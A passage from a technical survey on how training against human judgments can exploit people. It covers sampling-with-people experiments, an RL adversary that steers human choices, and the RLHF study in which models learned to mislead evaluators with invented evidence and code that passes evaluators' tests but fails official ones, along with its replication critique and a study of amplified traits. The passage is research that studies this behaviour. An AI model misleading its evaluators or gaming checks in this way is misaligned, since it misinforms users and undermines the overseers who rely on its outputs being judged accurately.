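Treating fragility as a question of sample efficiency is therefore reasonable for errors raters can recognize, such as the commas. For errors the raters share, the question is whether they could judge better with more time, better tools or more expertise. A rater who can't tell which of two answers is correct could avoid rewarding the wrong one by saying so, but a pairwise comparison with only two possible replies doesn't allow that.

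## Experiments on people and on models trained from their comparisons

Ten years before RLHF became popular, cognitive scientists ran searches on human judgment to learn what people have in mind when they think of a horse or a trustworthy face. They used each choice to determine what to show next. In later experiments, researchers trained a neural network to steer people's decisions, or trained language models on human feedback and checked whether people misjudged the results.

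### A random walk steered by choices

In 2007 Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, made a person one component of a sampling algorithm. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms that explore a probability distribution π by a random walk. Each step proposes a small random change from the current state x to a new state x*, then accepts or rejects it. One valid rule, known as the Barker rule, accepts the change with probability

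π(x*) / (π(x*) + π(x)).

In the long run, a walk that follows this rule visits each state in proportion to its probability.

In the experiments, a person took over the accepting and rejecting. The screen showed the current object and an altered version, and the person picked the one that came from a certain category, such as giraffes. The chosen object became the current one. Boundary Attack has the same accept step but uses a classifier's label instead of a person's choice.

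Let p(x) be the probability of object x under a person's idea of the category. If the person has no other reason to favor either object, the chance that the new object x*, rather than x, is the real member is p(x*) / (p(x*) + p(x)). Sanborn and Griffiths assumed that people choose x* with that same probability, a common pattern called probability matching. Their choices then follow the Barker rule, so the walk recovers the category by visiting each object in proportion to its probability under p.

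Suppose there are only two objects, and a person considers A three times as typical as B and chooses A 75% of the time. If the walk spends 75 of every 100 steps at A, it moves from A to B about 75 × 0.25 ≈ 19 times and from B to A about 25 × 0.75 ≈ 19 times. Because these moves balance, the 75-to-25 split stays stable, and the experimenter can infer how typical the person considers each object from how often the walk visits it.

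This is also the Bradley-Terry model, with log p(x) as the approval function. The method depends on people sometimes choosing the less typical object. If a person always chose the more typical one, the walk would settle on the single most typical object, and the experimenter would learn nothing about how much the category varies. If people choose more consistently than probability matching predicts but still make some errors, the walk has the right peaks but too little spread.

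Sanborn and Griffiths first tested the method on categories they had taught. Participants learned to tell ocean fish, which could have any height, from farm fish, whose heights clustered around an average of 3.66 or 4.72 cm. Each person then made about 240 choices, spread over three walks with different starting heights. The walks usually met after about 20 choices each. The averages recovered from the remaining choices matched the taught ones well, but the recovered spreads were somewhat too wide. These results come from 40 people. The researchers excluded eight others because their walks never met.

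A second test used stick figures with nine adjustable dimensions. One participant's walks for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs ended in different regions, and the average figure in each region resembled the right animal. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Hsu, Martin and colleagues, 2019) later extended the method to large collections of existing images and texts, where no set of adjustable dimensions is available.

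### Sliders instead of two-way choices

A two-way choice supplies at most one bit, and the experimenter has to decide how large the proposed changes should be, because small changes make the walk slow and large ones make it imprecise. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) replaced the choice with a slider. The participant adjusts one dimension of the stimulus, such as the hue of a color, until it best fits a word, and the next participant adjusts another dimension. A slider with 101 positions could supply up to 6.7 bits per answer, though people don't set it precisely enough to reach that.

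The underlying model extends Bradley-Terry to many options. If ℓᵢ is how well position i fits the word, a participant chooses it with probability

exp(γℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γℓⱼ),

where γ measures how consistent people are. Suppose three positions have fits of 0, 1 and 2. With γ = 1, participants choose the best one 67% of the time, and with γ = 2 they choose it 87% of the time. The experimenter can raise γ by averaging several people's settings before moving on. This gradually turns a method for sampling what people have in mind into a method for finding the stimulus that they rate highest, which is much closer to what preference training does.

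The table gives the size of the main experiments. The total numbers of answers are calculated from the number of walks, their length and the number of people who answered at each step.

| Experiment | Dimensions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish heights (Sanborn and Griffiths) | 1 | 9,600 choices | Average heights close to those taught |
| Pleasant chords (Harrison and colleagues) | 2 | 2,000 slider settings | Peaks at the intervals of Western music |
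| Colors for eight words (Harrison and colleagues) | 3 | 1,200 slider settings | Better ratings than 1,200 two-way choices achieved |
| Emotional speech (Harrison and colleagues) | 7 | 4,620 slider settings | Intended emotion rated 0.9 points above the others on a four-point scale |
| Faces for six adjectives (Harrison and colleagues) | 10 | 4,500 slider settings | Good matches after one pass through the dimensions |

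The color experiment compared the two kinds of answer by having new participants rate how well each color fitted words such as "lavender" and "eggshell". The slider produced higher-rated colors, and did so sooner. Its advantage remained when the researchers allowed for the extra time a slider takes, tried other sizes of proposed change and reworded the question. Averaging ten slider settings at each step improved the colors further but required ten times as many answers.

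The face experiment comes closest to preference training, because a neural network produced the candidates. StyleGAN, a generator of realistic portraits, has too many internal settings for people to adjust one by one, so Harrison and colleagues kept only the ten directions that accounted for the most variation. At each step, they averaged five people's slider settings. One pass through the ten directions, or 50 slider settings, was enough to reach a face that other people rated as a good match for an adjective such as "trustworthy", "intelligent" or "serious".

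The faces don't belong to real people, so the ratings don't measure anyone's actual trustworthiness. Harrison and colleagues warn against confusing such judgments with facts. If participants give an intelligent-looking face glasses, this shows a stereotype, not that people who wear glasses are more intelligent. The participants weren't deceived, since the task was about appearances. But the experiment shows that a few answers can be enough to produce a face that people trust, once a generator has reduced the search to ten meaningful directions.

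The generator also limited what the search could find. StyleGAN's training photographs overrepresented some groups, and Harrison and colleagues think this contributed to the large share of white faces in the results. The responses a policy tends to produce limit preference training in the same way.

Other researchers have since used the slider method on singing, visual patterns and aesthetic taste, according to *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026). That paper returns to two-way choices, still changes one dimension at a time, and replaces the human participant with a language model that can read images.

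### An adversary trained on a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) set out to steer people against their own interests. In their simplest task, a participant repeatedly chooses between a square on the left and one on the right and sees a smiling face if the choice earns a reward. Before each choice, an adversary decides whether each square will earn a reward. It tries to make the participant prefer one square, the target, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so neither is better than the other. Someone without a preference would choose the target half the time.

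The adversary was a reinforcement learning agent. Dezfouli and colleagues judged that people answer too slowly to train it directly on the very large number of games it needed, so they fitted a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. Each game had 100 choices, giving about 48,000 in total. The adversary then practiced against this network, much as an attacker practices against a substitute classifier or a policy trains against a reward model.

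The researchers tested the finished adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary achieved 76.4% against the network itself, so most of what it had learned carried over to real people. In simulated games, it worked by placing the target's rewards on turns when the participant was likely to choose the target and see them, and the other square's rewards on turns when the participant was unlikely to choose that square and would mostly miss them.

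This is a real exploit of human learning, found by searching a fitted model. But the 50% baseline is easy to beat. A simple schedule that delivered the target's rewards early might also have produced a clear preference, so the result doesn't show how much training helped the adversary. The weakness the adversary exploited is also general, since people can learn only from the rewards they see. The same approach worked in a task that required people to hold back a response and in a game about sharing money. In the money game, Dezfouli and colleagues also used it to train a version that steered people toward fair outcomes.

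### A language model that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known test of exploitation in RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with human-like rewards on two tasks where they could check every output, and measured whether people could still tell right outputs from wrong ones.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on examples and then applied reinforcement learning.

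Wen and colleagues tried three reward signals. Only the general reward for question answering came from a reward model fitted to pairwise votes, using 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena. The task-specific reward for question answering came from a reward model fitted to 8,525 examples in which people had judged one answer and its argument at a time. For programming, there was no large set of human judgments to learn from. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward imitated human evaluation fairly accurately, with a correlation of 0.59 with a person's verdict, compared with 0.63 between two people.

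Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, evaluated answers to the questions, and 10 students with Python experience evaluated the programs. They had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced each output. The researchers sampled 250 questions and 250 programming problems.

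Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness hardly changed. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only items the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, pairwise votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
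| Questions, individual judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. They hadn't become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

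Wen and colleagues also compared the outputs of the original and trained models. Both models invented evidence for wrong answers, but the trained model's evidence was more relevant and included statistics that impressed evaluators. The trained model also less often began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Its programs were harder to read, avoided the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's own. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the evaluator rejected it because it failed the first test they tried.

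A control experiment used true correctness as the reward. On 160 of the 250 items for each task, the model trained this way gave more correct answers, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than with the human-like rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, which depended on rewards that differed from correctness. The control also shows that a correct answer doesn't always convince people. The question-answering model wasn't rewarded for explaining itself well, and its arguments left many evaluators unsure.

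### Why the result did not replicate

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this work and began by rerunning the question-answering experiment with pairwise votes. They reproduced the main training result, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

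The cause was in the code, which cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the policy. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the passage. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so training was left to improve how convincing the argument sounded.

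Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, let the policy reason before answering, and switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues also tested the effect of the shortened passages by restoring them while keeping the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage clearly made a large difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, and they concluded that the exploitation of the reward model had disappeared in this test too. That conclusion depends on their definition of exploitation, which requires accuracy to fall. A policy that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance is still being rewarded for something other than accuracy.

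The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may partly explain why the trained model wrote such dense programs.

The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say the flawed rewards were a deliberate part of the design, since real judges can't check a long article in a few minutes either. They add that widely used training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they never instructed a model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. A forum commenter objected that the original paper had presented its setup as ordinary practice, and that other papers cite it as a natural example.

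The critics are more convincing about whether the setup was typical. The reward model never saw the passage, which limited it more than the evaluators, who could search the text for three minutes. The setup also hid most of the passage from the policy, which doesn't imitate any human weakness. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a well-built training pipeline makes models more misleading.

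The experiment is still evidence about people, because human evaluators who had the full passage accepted far more wrong answers from a model trained to score well with a judge that could not check its answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the programming experiment, or the experiment with individual judgments. Their corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people find those wrong answers more convincing than before.

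Both results fit the earlier example in which flattery accounted for most of the gain in approval when quality hardly varied or hardly affected the judgment. The shortened passages created both conditions. With the full passage, the policy could earn reward by being right, and much of its improvement was in correctness.

### Flattery and other biases in comparison data

Sharma and colleagues' 2023 finding about agreement with users in HH-RLHF shows that comparisons can favor flattery even when the pipeline works as intended. They also tested whether people could be misled, but Wen and colleagues point out that the model in that test had explicit instructions to deceive. That test shows what a model can do to people, but it doesn't show what training on comparisons would teach the model. Wen and colleagues also cite studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive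 or long, and another in which a model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write longer and worse responses.

The source of the feedback also matters. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the experiment, but they consider it established that training on user feedback has produced misleading behavior in deployed products. A user who rates a conversation is also the person the model may be flattering, whereas a paid rater usually judges someone else's conversation. Evidence from one setting therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

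An unwanted trait can spread even if raters don't like it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model whose better answers had an irrelevant habit of mentioning "AI" in nearly every sentence. Its answers without the habit were unhelpful or harmful. The habit appeared mainly when the prompt contained the words "can you". GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers kept the best and worst as a pair.

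In 41.21% of these pairs (about 2,110), the winner had the habit and the loser didn't. The reverse occurred in only 0.12% (about 6). Yet when Hahm and colleagues showed the judge pairs with similar content, it preferred the answer without the keyword 79.4% of the time. The reward model was fitted to comparisons that recorded only which answer won, and it learned the opposite preference, favoring the answer with the keyword in 76.9% of such pairs.

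Training with either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization then raised the share of answers with the habit from 19.4% to 100%. Picking the best of 16 samples raised it to 60%. The same selection method also amplified nine other traits, including praise for Tesla, sexist claims and a stated wish to keep existing.

Another version of the model showed the habit equally often on all prompts, so the habit's rate under best-of-n sampling can be compared with the highest rate possible. If an answer with the habit always beat one without it, the selected answer would lack the habit only when all n samples lacked it.

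| Samples | Selected answers with the habit | If the habit always won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | Nearly 100% |

Selection came close to the limit without needing a search for a hidden weakness, as expected for a trait that the policy already shows in nearly half its answers.

Human raters gave similar results. Twenty people each picked the best and worst of four answers for 50 prompts. Only the best answer had the habit in 36.05% of the 993 usable cases, and only the worst had it in 1.31%. But the training used only GPT-4.1's rankings, so the experiment doesn't show how noise in ordinary human comparisons would change the outcome.

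The answers that won really were better, so this isn't exploitation in the strict sense. Raters could judge every pair correctly and still train a model to advertise a car. The habit spread because the better answers always had it. When Hahm and colleagues gave answers with and without the habit similar quality, it didn't spread. When answers with the habit were only slightly better than the rest, best-of-16 selection still tripled its rate, from 11.0% to 33.2%.

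The researchers also mixed tainted pairs, in which only the winner had the habit, into the otherwise ordinary HH-RLHF dataset. A 5% share of these pairs amplified the habit about as much as the original data did. They also used the tainted comparisons to train two clean models, whose own answers didn't link the habit to quality. The habit still spread, but much less, from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

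More feedback helped only partly. Hahm and colleagues repeated the cycle of training the policy, collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model. After the first round nearly every new answer had the habit, so both answers in a pair usually had it and comparing them gave no information about it. In the fifth round the habit finally spread much more slowly, but quality also improved much more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features also limited both the habit and the improvement in quality. The habit appeared in 59% and 67% of their answers, but their win rates against the starting model were only 64% and 70%. A third reached a win rate above 90%, but every answer had the habit.

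These results suggest fixing the problem by comparing answers that differ in little besides the habit, as the researchers did when they tested the judge. Someone must first suspect the habit, which is easy for a repeated keyword but harder for a political slant. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between habit and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links.

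### How finely tuned the exploits are

Each exploit in these experiments is simple enough to describe in a sentence. The trained models cited evidence that sounded relevant, argued consistently for one answer, wrote at length, agreed with the user or passed the tests that people tend to write. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary showed people some rewards and hid others. These tricks work on many people and many prompts, and none depends on a text's exact wording the way an image that fools a classifier depends on exact pixel values.

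This suggests a search with a low effective dimension, but nobody has measured that dimension. Wen and colleagues' policies had billions of weights, and being able to describe the changes briefly doesn't prove that only a few directions mattered. Researchers could test this by repeating the training with only a few adjustable numbers, as Morris and colleagues did for mathematics, and checking whether people still accepted more wrong answers.

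The design of the experiments also favored exploits that work across people. Harrison and colleagues had new participants rate the faces and colors. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their network to one group of people and tested the adversary on another. Wen and colleagues used a general reward based on votes from Chatbot Arena users and recruited their evaluators from Upwork. An exploit that worked only on the people who supplied the answers would have failed these tests, and the researchers would have had no reason to report it.

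None of these studies looked for finely tuned adversarial text, meaning text that misleads a reader when a close paraphrase would not. Wen and colleagues, for instance, didn't paraphrase the misleading arguments to see whether they lost their effect. The closest evidence concerns images. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that small changes designed to fool neural networks also shift people's judgments of what a picture shows, though the effect on people was far smaller than the effect on machines. The changes came from machine-learning models rather than a search that queried people, so they don't show what such a search could achieve.

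Nobody has tested a search of that kind thoroughly. An attack on a classifier may use several thousand queries on one image, but the longest walks in the face experiment used only 250 slider settings. The tens of thousands of votes behind Wen and colleagues' reward model were spread over a wide range of prompts, with few on any one. With so few answers about any single stimulus, these experiments could reveal tricks that work on almost everyone, but they would probably have missed a weakness that takes thousands of answers to locate.
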